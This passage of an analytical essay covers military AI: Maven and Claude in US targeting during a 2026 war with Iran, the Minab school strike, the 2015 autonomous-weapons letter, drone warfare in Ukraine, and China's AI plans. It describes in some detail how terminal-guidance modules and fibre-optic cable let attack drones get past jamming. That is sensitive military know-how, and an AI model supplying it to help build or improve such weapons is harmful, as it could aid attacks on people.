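Part of the disagreement is about words. A database that cross-references intelligence on people can produce a list of suspects, whether or not the army calls that identification. The more important dispute is about how carefully anyone checked the list, and the public evidence on this consists of the officers' testimony and the army's denial. The officers had direct knowledge, and one said that the human role amounted to a stamp of approval, an admission that reflects badly on the officer's own work. But nobody outside the army has been able to compare their accounts with its records. If the officers described the allowance for civilian deaths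 correctly, commanders chose it and could have set the same limit for targets that humans had found, so one can't infer from the death toll in Gaza how much harm the software did.

### Maven's spread, and the addition of Claude

Maven began to spread well beyond the Middle East during the same period. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Maven is now in use at all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region or field. Maven has replaced six to ten older systems, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budget data. NATO bought a version for its operations command in March 2025, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*.

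Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 about a year later, but the estimate relies on a claim by Palantir, which sells the system, that the number doubles every six months. The budget is firmer evidence. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formal programme with its own place in the budget, and asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network in fiscal 2027.

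The other change was the addition of a frontier model. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to put Claude, Anthropic's language model, on classified networks, and Claude later became part of Maven. Accounts of what it does there differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that humans still drove the targeting. Both may be true, since a summary of what several reports contain about a building can easily affect where that building comes on a list. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from its contracts in a dispute over limits on Claude's use.)

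Claude had already played some part in the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) counts at least two American operations with confirmed AI use, including this raid and the Iran operation. Steckler notes that how AI was used remains unclear. The raid therefore shows that a frontier model had been used in combat, but it is not evidence that the model made the raid more likely to succeed.

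### The targeting figures from the war with Iran

Since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, officials and journalists have quoted several large numbers about AI and targets, often as if they all measured the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 a day | Targets processed before computer vision | An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
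| 1,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision | The same official |
| 5,000 a day | Targets processed after the addition of Claude | The same official |
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck by US forces | Press reports |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck by US forces | The White House and the Pentagon |

Processing a target means finding it, identifying it and preparing it for a decision. Striking it also requires someone to approve the attack and send a weapon. The first three figures describe how fast an office can work, and the last two describe what American forces did. The first three all depend on one person, whose agency produced Maven's computer-vision models.

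Kane and Chaudhry write of 13,000 "strikes" by the United States, but the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of 13,000 targets in remarks quoted in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. One target may take several strikes, so the number of American strikes was probably higher.

If US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, they struck about 342 a day, or 7 percent of the 5,000 a day that the official said Maven's users could process. Something other than target processing must have limited the campaign.

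The increase from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 could have made a real difference, because processing 13,000 targets at the earlier rate would have taken more than four months. But 1,000 a day was already about three times the average rate of attack, and roughly equal to the number struck on the busiest reported day. The further increase to 5,000, which the official credited to Claude, had no obvious effect on the number of targets struck, though it may have saved analysts' time or let commanders choose from a longer list. The comparison has limits, because planners had surely prepared many of the targets before the war, and a force that attacks only some of the targets it processes needs spare capacity.

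CSIS appears to be wrong in describing the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If American forces could manage nearly half the pace in 2003, before Maven existed, Maven did not multiply it by ten. The tenfold figure probably comes from the processing rates, which rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000.

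US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours but averaged about 325 a day over the other 37 days, even as their use of AI increased. Daily use of generative AI in Maven rose by more than 4,000 percent over the campaign to a peak of about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what its staff had used it for.

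The limits included weapons and targets worth hitting. According to Defense One, the war showed that Pentagon planners needed better tools for matching operations to the munitions available over 90 days. After a ceasefire from 8 April to 8 July, American forces bombed Iran for about two more weeks to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then reported that he had exhausted most of the targets, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which cites Axios. A shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, also influenced the decision to stop.

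### The school in Minab

The best-documented error happened on the first morning of the war, when at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has confirmed the names of 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that American cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry.

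The school had once been part of a military base. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target when they reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, although satellite images showed a painted sports field and no remaining watchtowers. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems did not communicate.

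Maven's role is less certain. Officials said in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In October Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the internal review, that Maven had included the site among its recommendations and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's findings, specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. In 2025 the Pentagon had ended its programme for reducing civilian casualties, as *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported soon after the strike.

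These accounts are consistent. The false label came from an old database, and a team without AI could have made the same mistake. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps and databases. But fusion is meant to bring scattered information together, and here the one note that mattered was not included. Human approval did not prevent the mistake either, apparently because the humans relied on the same label as the software.

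CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Outsiders can't check this because the Pentagon does not publish an error rate. Even an error rate of 1% would mean that American forces attacked about 130 wrong sites in 38 days. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, argues that a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of its AI-assisted operations. He adds that militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

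### Whether the war vindicated Work

Good evidence supports the case that the Third Offset Strategy was vindicated. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, presents the war as a demonstration of what decades of investment in faster targeting could achieve. Brennan cites Cooper's statement that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. AI also helped protect American crews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said it had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

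Steckler uses a different measure and finds that the faster strikes brought no strategic success. Cooper may well have met his objective of degrading Iranian forces, but the government also wanted to end the war on its own terms, and it has not. Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported in late August that no way out was in sight, despite President Trump's repeated claims of victory. Three months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. American and Israeli forces had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war, and his son had replaced him. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

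Steckler's finding is more persuasive about AI's effect on the war, but Work's narrower forecast about how commanders would choose targets still came true. Work never promised that finding targets faster would make a government give in, and bombing had often failed to achieve that long before AI.

The sceptical forecast in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) also did fairly well. Lindsay argued that AI succeeds in business because companies have plentiful data and stable rules, and that war tends to remove both. He expected militaries to use AI mostly where conditions were orderly, and he warned of more complicated administration and of unnoticed human suffering in long, limited conflicts. An air campaign against fixed sites, planned at headquarters that Iran could not easily disrupt, is about as orderly as war gets. The months that followed look like the long, limited conflict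 he described. His joke that war at machine speed would always be ten years away looks weaker now, at least for preparing targets.

The war was a poor test of the offset because Work wanted an advantage over states that could match American missiles and sensors, which Iran could not. China could jam data links, attack satellites and strike the bases from which American drones fly, so Maven would have less data when commanders needed it most. American forces would also have many more targets to attack and would probably run short of missiles sooner, and faster processing would not prevent that shortage.

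## The 2015 open letter and autonomous weapons in Ukraine

While Work was promoting human-machine teams at the Pentagon, many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on some autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. By January 2016 the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037, along with more than 17,000 other people. Communications of the ACM (2015) listed Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the signatories, and quoted Walsh's hope that the letter would "help move the UN talks along".

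The signatories made four forecasts in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015):

- Feasibility: armed forces would be able to deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades".
- Race: if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable".
- Cheap mass: the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no costly or rare raw materials.
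- Spread: it was "only a matter of time" before they reached the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords.

Only the feasibility forecast has a date, and that date is loose. The signatories' definition of an autonomous weapon matters more than the dates. It is close to the Pentagon's, and their example was armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria. They excluded remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions", and those make up most of the drones in Ukraine.

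The 2015 open letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". That wording would have allowed a ship to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The letter did not specify how much human control is meaningful, and diplomats have argued about it ever since.

The signatories acknowledged that machines could spare the lives of the owner's soldiers, but answered that this would make it easier to start a war. Evan Ackerman, a technology journalist at IEEE Spectrum, replied within days. He agreed with the signatories that the weapons would be cheap, but concluded that no ban could work because almost anyone could buy the parts. He argued that engineers should try to make armed robots behave ethically. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued for years that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers.

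### How pilots fly attack drones, and how jamming stops them

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. The pilot watches live video from a camera on the drone's nose, steers by radio, and flies it into the target. Ukrainian operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, said that FPV missions typically succeed only about 10 to 15 percent of the time, though highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent.

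Some of the failures occur because the pilot has to steer with a signal that can lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck driving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres. Others occur because hills and buildings block the radio signal, and the drone is most likely to drop behind one as it descends towards its target.

Jamming is the largest problem. A jammer broadcasts on the frequencies that the drone uses and drowns out the pilot's commands. Russian forces fit valuable vehicles with portable jammers that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and run much larger ones that cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too.

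The small jammers cut the link when the pilot needs it most, but only briefly, because a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Software that can steer for that long can therefore defeat many of these jammers, and it is far easier to write than software that can search a battlefield and decide what to attack.

### Terminal guidance

Ukrainian companies sell terminal guidance as an add-on for ordinary FPV drones. One of them, The Fourth Law, makes a module with a camera and a small computer that costs about $50 to $100. CSIS describes how such systems work:

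1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by radio.
2. If jamming interrupts the flight on the way, some systems can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
3. The pilot finds a target in the video and flips a switch. A box appears around the target.
4. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link works.
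5. The drone hits the target, with or without a signal.

In combat the software can recognise targets from about 1 km away on average, so the pilot can lock on well before the drone reaches a small jammer. One widely used system, the VGI-9, can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h. New operators learn to use such systems in 30 minutes to a day. The software is worse at choosing where to hit. The drone usually reaches a tank but may miss the thin armour, and so disable the tank without destroying it.

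CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The drop in drones per target follows from the higher success rate, since a crew needs about seven drones on average for one hit at a success rate of 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

The figures come from interviews, some with the manufacturers, and nobody has published a controlled trial. Crews may also save guided drones for easier or more valuable targets. The gain over a highly skilled pilot is smaller, roughly a doubling. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from making beginners useful, which matters a great deal to an army that loses experienced pilots.

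Russian figures are no more reliable. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites a Russian claim that the Lancet, a flying munition costing $30,000 to $35,000, hit its target 77.7 percent of the time. Independent trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, but they depend largely on published footage, and units have little reason to publish their misses.

### Fibre-optic cable

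Fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem without any AI. The drone carries a spool and unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam and hills don't block the connection. The pilot gets a clear picture until impact. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

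Russian units were the first to use these drones in large numbers, and Ukrainian units followed. By September 2026, these drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The share may be quite different in Ukraine's other forces.

The growing use of fibre-optic drones weakens a common argument that jamming would force armies to take humans out of the decision to attack. Jamming created demand for drones that work without radio, and at short range a cable meets that demand while keeping the pilot in control to the end. A cable can't reach an oil depot 200 km away, so the pressure towards autonomy is strongest in long-range attacks.

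### Cheap mass, mostly with a human pilot

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Even the 7 million planned for 2026 may not be enough, since a brigade that needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month has had only several hundred. RBC-Ukraine's *Millions of drones a year* (2026) quotes the deputy defence minister as saying that drones have created a strike zone up to 20 km deep, which he wants to extend to 100 km. Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026).

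Russia publishes no comparable series. Putin's figure of more than 1.5 million drones for 2024 counted those that troops received. Steckler puts each side's current output in the millions of drones per year.

These drones have changed the fighting. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributed 95 percent of battlefield strikes to them (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov had championed drones in office, so he is hardly neutral, but other evidence also shows their effect. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, found that drones had forced both sides to pull tanks and artillery several kilometres back from the front.

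Few of the drones had any AI in the years for which figures exist. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of that year's output. Euromaidan Press, citing the Financial Times, reported that in 2025 the Pentagon paid for 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukraine, enough for about 0.8 percent of the drones Ukraine made that year. Both figures cover single purchases and exclude modules that manufacturers or brigades bought themselves, so the true shares were higher. In August 2026 Steckler wrote that "many" FPV drones had some AI, though most were still only as effective as their pilots. Nobody has published a total for 2026 or any reliable figure for Russia.

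The open letter was right that autonomous weapons would be cheap to mass-produce. A guidance module can cost $50, and Ukrainian developers keep costs down by adapting free, open-source vision software and training small models for narrow jobs. But parts are harder to get than the letter's comparison with a rifle suggests. Russia has had to smuggle Nvidia computer modules for the Lancet, and China restricts sales of drone parts to Ukraine.

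The signatories forecast cheap autonomous weapons, but the great majority of the millions of drones in Ukraine are piloted, a kind the letter excluded. Drones with terminal guidance also fall outside the letter's definition, since a human still picks the target. By that definition, the mass spread of autonomous weapons that the signatories predicted has not yet happened, and Ukraine's production figures are not evidence that it has.

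### Attacks in which software may have chosen the target

Israel's Harpy, a weapon that picks its own target, dates from around 1990, long before the letter. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Radars are easy to find because they broadcast their own position. The signatories had in mind targets that are harder to find, including people.

The most famous later case is from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described how forces allied with the Tripoli government had attacked Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops a year earlier. According to the panel, the troops were hunted down by either drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which their makers had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not establish that anyone had used it in autonomous mode or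 that it had killed anybody. Many news outlets still reported the attack as the first time a machine had killed someone autonomously. The Kargu-2's manufacturer said that a human operator has to approve each attack.

The cases from the war in Ukraine have similar gaps.

| System | Place and year | What public sources report | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 (Turkish) | Libya, 2020 | Used against retreating troops; could attack without a data link | Whether it was in autonomous mode, and whether it killed anyone |
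| V2U (Russian) | Ukraine, 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence said it could search for and select targets by itself | A particular attack in which it did so |
| Bumblebee (American) | Ukraine, 2025 | More than 1,000 combat flights by the spring; software can fly the final attack | Whether software ever picked the target |
| Hornet (American) | Russia, 2026 | More than 10,000 used in three months; most strikes used AI guidance and targeting | Whether a person approved each target |

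The Hornet matters most because Ukraine has used so many of them. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that it has a range of more than 200 km and an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". A defence source said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, which would mean more than 5,000 such strikes in three months. A Russian security source quoted by the state agency Tass on the same day said that most of the drones attacking Russia follow pre-programmed routes, while operators actively control some of those sent against the most valuable targets.

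A human chooses the target when planners send a Hornet to a particular fuel depot and the software only has to find the depot in the camera image, but the software chooses it when they send the Hornet along a highway to attack any military truck it finds. The Pentagon's loose definition of semi-autonomous weapons makes this distinction even less clear. The public record doesn't show whether Ukrainian forces are carrying out thousands of autonomous attacks or hardly any.

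Ruzic asserts that Russian targeting algorithms "operate without meaningful human review" but gives no source. His own example, a Lancet strike on a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun in January 2026, doesn't fit the claim well. A reconnaissance drone passed on the gun's position before the Lancet attacked, which looks like ordinary human targeting.

Other observers still see autonomous attacks as rare. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), published in March, found that the AI in Ukrainian systems still mostly worked with a human in the loop. In November, activists said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in "select instances" but had not been rolled out widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The activists' statement is good evidence because campaigners for a ban have no reason to play the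 problem down.

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Human operators controlled all of the machines from a distance, so reports of "fully unmanned" operations can mislead.

Recognising targets reliably is still hard. Software on a drone has to tell a working tank from a burnt-out one, and a soldier from a civilian. Steckler notes that the best detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, and that models capable of more careful reasoning take too long to decide. A larger drone can carry a better computer but costs too much to be expendable.

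The feasibility forecast nevertheless came true. Within about ten years, companies were selling drones that could find and attack an object their software had labelled a military vehicle. CSIS said in 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" because the technology was not good enough, but it counted a system as autonomous only if it could pursue its goals largely by itself in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The signatories had claimed only that deployment would be feasible. By 2025 it was feasible for a commander who didn't care about hitting wrecks or civilians, but probably not for one who did, at least with a cheap drone.

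### A race between two armies, and the missing terrorists

Russia and Ukraine react to each other. Jamming led to guidance modules and fibre-optic cable. As Ukraine got better at shooting down slow propeller drones, Russia turned to jet-powered ones, and by September 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of those. Russia now plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar munitions in 2027, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. The spending figure relies on Ukraine's account of Russian plans, because it comes from internal Russian documents that President Zelenskyy described in a speech.

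None of this is good evidence for the race forecast. Two countries at war will build more of any weapon that works, whether or not any other country is interested in AI. Most of the money has gone to drones that people pilot or that fly fixed routes. The signatories predicted a global race among states that were mostly at peace, and whether the great powers' spending amounts to one is a separate question. They also never defined "push ahead", so it is hard to check whether any power has met their condition.

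No public case so far supports the forecast that autonomous weapons would reach terrorists. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, but its fighters flew them by hand. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, counts drones in several Middle Eastern wars and in African civil wars as autonomous weapons, which stretches the term to include piloted drones. In Libya, the force with the Kargu-2 was fighting for a UN-recognised government. The signatories also worried that dictators would use the weapons to control their own people. No public evidence shows this either, though many people would call Putin a dictator.

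The signatories' phrase "only a matter of time" sets no deadline, so no particular year can prove them wrong. Their reasoning still looks sound, because much of the software is free and a capable programmer could adapt it. Ukrainian companies have tried to slow the spread by encrypting their software and locking some systems with a PIN code. They told CSIS that an enemy can copy captured hardware in weeks, but that good encryption makes the software much harder to copy. These protections may help against a militia that captures a drone, but they don't help if the militia writes its own code.

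### What became of the ban

The United States already had a policy on autonomous weapons in 2015. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A January 2023 revision kept these requirements, added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and set up a working group to advise the reviewers.

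The directive has never prohibited autonomous weapons. "Appropriate" judgment is a looser standard than the letter's "meaningful human control". A commander could exercise judgment when launching a drone into an area where only enemy vehicles are moving, then let software choose among them.

Most other governments have moved towards a treaty, though the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China abstaining. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting no, but support elsewhere held up, and another resolution received 163 votes in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

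Walsh had hoped to influence the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that was supposed to produce a binding treaty. Its members had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, one of the precedents that the signatories cited. But its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons.

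The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Worldwide, they counted 130 such states and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and the Russian delegation argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons.

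The last night of talks went badly for the treaty's supporters. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed. Løvold's organisation campaigns for a treaty, but the account of the final text agrees with the news reports. By Friday evening the majority had started to make concessions, and the planned "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

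States gave a group of government experts a mandate to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government and its ambassador Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate. Max Tegmark, who helped organise the 2015 letter, complained that they had agreed merely to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

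The ban therefore failed, at least for now, mainly because two of the states best able to build the weapons would not agree to negotiate one. Ackerman's objection, that people would build the weapons despite a ban, played little part because no ban existed.

A ban written on the letter's terms would also probably not have changed much in Ukraine. Piloted drones, fibre-optic drones and most terminal guidance would have remained legal. The Hornet might have been banned, depending on who picks its targets, but inspectors would have found that hard to establish because software settings and mission orders determine it.

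Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue it outside the convention. Governments agreed the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 that way, without the United States, China or Russia, which have never joined either treaty. Many countries destroyed their stocks as a result of the bans.

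## China's plan for AI-driven warfare

Robert Work wanted the Third Offset Strategy to keep the United States ahead of China, and Chinese officers studied it closely. In July 2017, less than three years after the Pentagon announced its search for an offset, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own timetable, with goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049.

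### The 2017 plan and the PLA's deadlines

The State Council, China's cabinet, divided its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan into three steps. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives them in English.

| Year | Goal for AI in China | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
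| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world; China is the main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |

Most of the plan is about civilian life, including courts, hospitals and orchards. The section on military-civilian cooperation is a single paragraph with no quantities or dates. The State Council used it to call for AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", which roughly means war-gaming, simulation and planning. It wanted universities, companies and arms makers to work together regularly so that the armed forces could adopt new AI quickly. This was part of military-civil fusion, a policy of exchanging technology between the armed forces and the civilian economy,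 which Xi Jinping had made a national strategy in 2015. The plan's only dated military targets are in its last two steps, where national defence is listed among the fields in which AI would be "widely used" by 2025 and its use "greatly expanded" by 2030.

The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few top AI researchers.

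China seems to have roughly met the civilian part of the 2025 step, because it required only "some" technologies to lead the world. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes China as a leader in facial recognition and competitive with the United States in large language models. It is much harder to tell whether the PLA was using AI widely by 2025.

The PLA's own goals are vaguer. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists them:

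- By 2027: "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization".
- By 2035: basically complete the modernisation of the armed forces.
- By 2049: have "world-class forces".

The Communist Party announced the 2027 goal in October 2020 and has not published its main requirements. American officials interpret it as a deadline for being able to fight and win a war over Taiwan. They may be right, but they are inferring this from Chinese military writings. The PLA's goal for AI is to "accelerate," which an army can do without reaching any particular level, so it will be hard to show at the end of 2027 that the PLA missed it.

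### How intelligentized warfare differs from networked warfare

PLA theorists divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization gave the army engines and armour, and informatization connects its forces through computer networks. Intelligentization adds AI to command, sensing and weapons. The stages overlap, which is why the PLA's 2027 goal includes all three.

Suppose a satellite and a coastal radar both detect a ship east of Taiwan. In an informatized force, both reports reach the same headquarters, where officers work out whether they describe one ship or two and decide how to respond. In an intelligentized force, software merges the reports, predicts the ship's course and proposes a missile unit to attack it. The PLA wants this automation partly because its networks now deliver more data than its staff can use.

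This much resembles the Maven Smart System. Some Chinese writers go further and expect intelligent machines to do most of the fighting while humans plan and supervise. A few predict a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to follow.

Since 2021, PLA writers have discussed a "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare. Under this concept, AI would search data from all the services for weak points in the American military system, such as a communications hub, and the PLA would strike those points instead of trying to wear down American forces everywhere.

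The Pentagon's December 2025 report, which mostly covers 2024, describes the PLA as "still developing" the theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare, seven years after the State Council's plan. The PLA may take a long time to settle them. It did not replace its 1999 joint doctrine with the current one until November 2020, and its own leaders have complained that the delay held back cooperation between the services.

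### Kania's forecast

In November 2017, four months after the plan appeared, *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) forecast what the PLA would do with AI. Elsa Kania was a fellow at the Washington think tank CNAS and had helped translate the plan. She used only open Chinese-language sources, including official documents, press reports, patents, and articles by officers and academics. From these she could learn what the PLA was interested in, but she warned that she could not judge how sophisticated its systems were.

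Kania expected the PLA to pursue five main uses of AI:

- Unmanned systems, including swarms of drones that could overwhelm the defences of an American aircraft carrier.
- Combining and analysing intelligence.
- War games, simulation and training.
- Information warfare, both attack and defence.
- Advice to commanders.

The program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 influenced PLA thinking about AI more than any war had. The PLA held high-level seminars about the match, and influential strategists concluded that AI could take on a large role in command. Go is a poor model of war, however, because both players can see the whole board and neither can break the rules.

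Kania warned that China might "equal or surpass" the United States in AI, and that the PLA would try to overtake American forces by taking a different approach. She thought the PLA might be more willing than the Pentagon to remove humans from some decisions, although she did not expect full autonomy soon.

She had many doubts about her own forecast. The PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy. LinkedIn data showed 850,000 people working in AI in the United States and only 50,000 in China, though the data probably undercounted China because fewer people there used LinkedIn. The PLA might struggle to collect and share the military data that algorithms need, and private companies might not want to work with the PLA.

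Kania was unsure how the PLA's command habits would affect its use of AI. PLA commanders often bypassed the officers below them and used new communications technology to direct small units themselves. Leaders who distrusted their officers might be glad to rely on software instead, or they might be just as reluctant to give up control to a machine. The Communist Party might also see AI as a political risk. Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticised the party.

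Kania wrote only that China "may" have the potential to catch up, so later events cannot disprove her warning. Her list of uses for AI is easier to check.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

The best public evidence comes from two studies of PLA purchasing in 2023 and 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes something it wants and invites companies to bid. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded.

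PLA units requested software to track ships, recognise submarines by their sound and work out the orbits of satellites. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for tools to translate Ukrainian documents, produce deepfake videos from a library of samples, and search the internet for early signs of an epidemic. Together, the two studies found requests or contracts for all five uses on Kania's list.

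Probasco and colleagues see an emphasis in the requests on countering American strengths at sea and in space. This is their judgement rather than a count, because many requests were too vague to sort by task. It is hard for others to check because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

A procurement notice shows what the PLA intends to acquire. Before units can use the tool widely, a company has to win the contract and build it, and the unit that requested it has to test it. If it works, the PLA still has to buy it in quantity and train people to use it. A request therefore shows at most that a project has reached the announced stage, and a contract award shows that it is funded. Probasco and colleagues note that the requests do not show whether anyone delivered a workable product, and that many were probably for prototypes, with small budgets and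 deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system.

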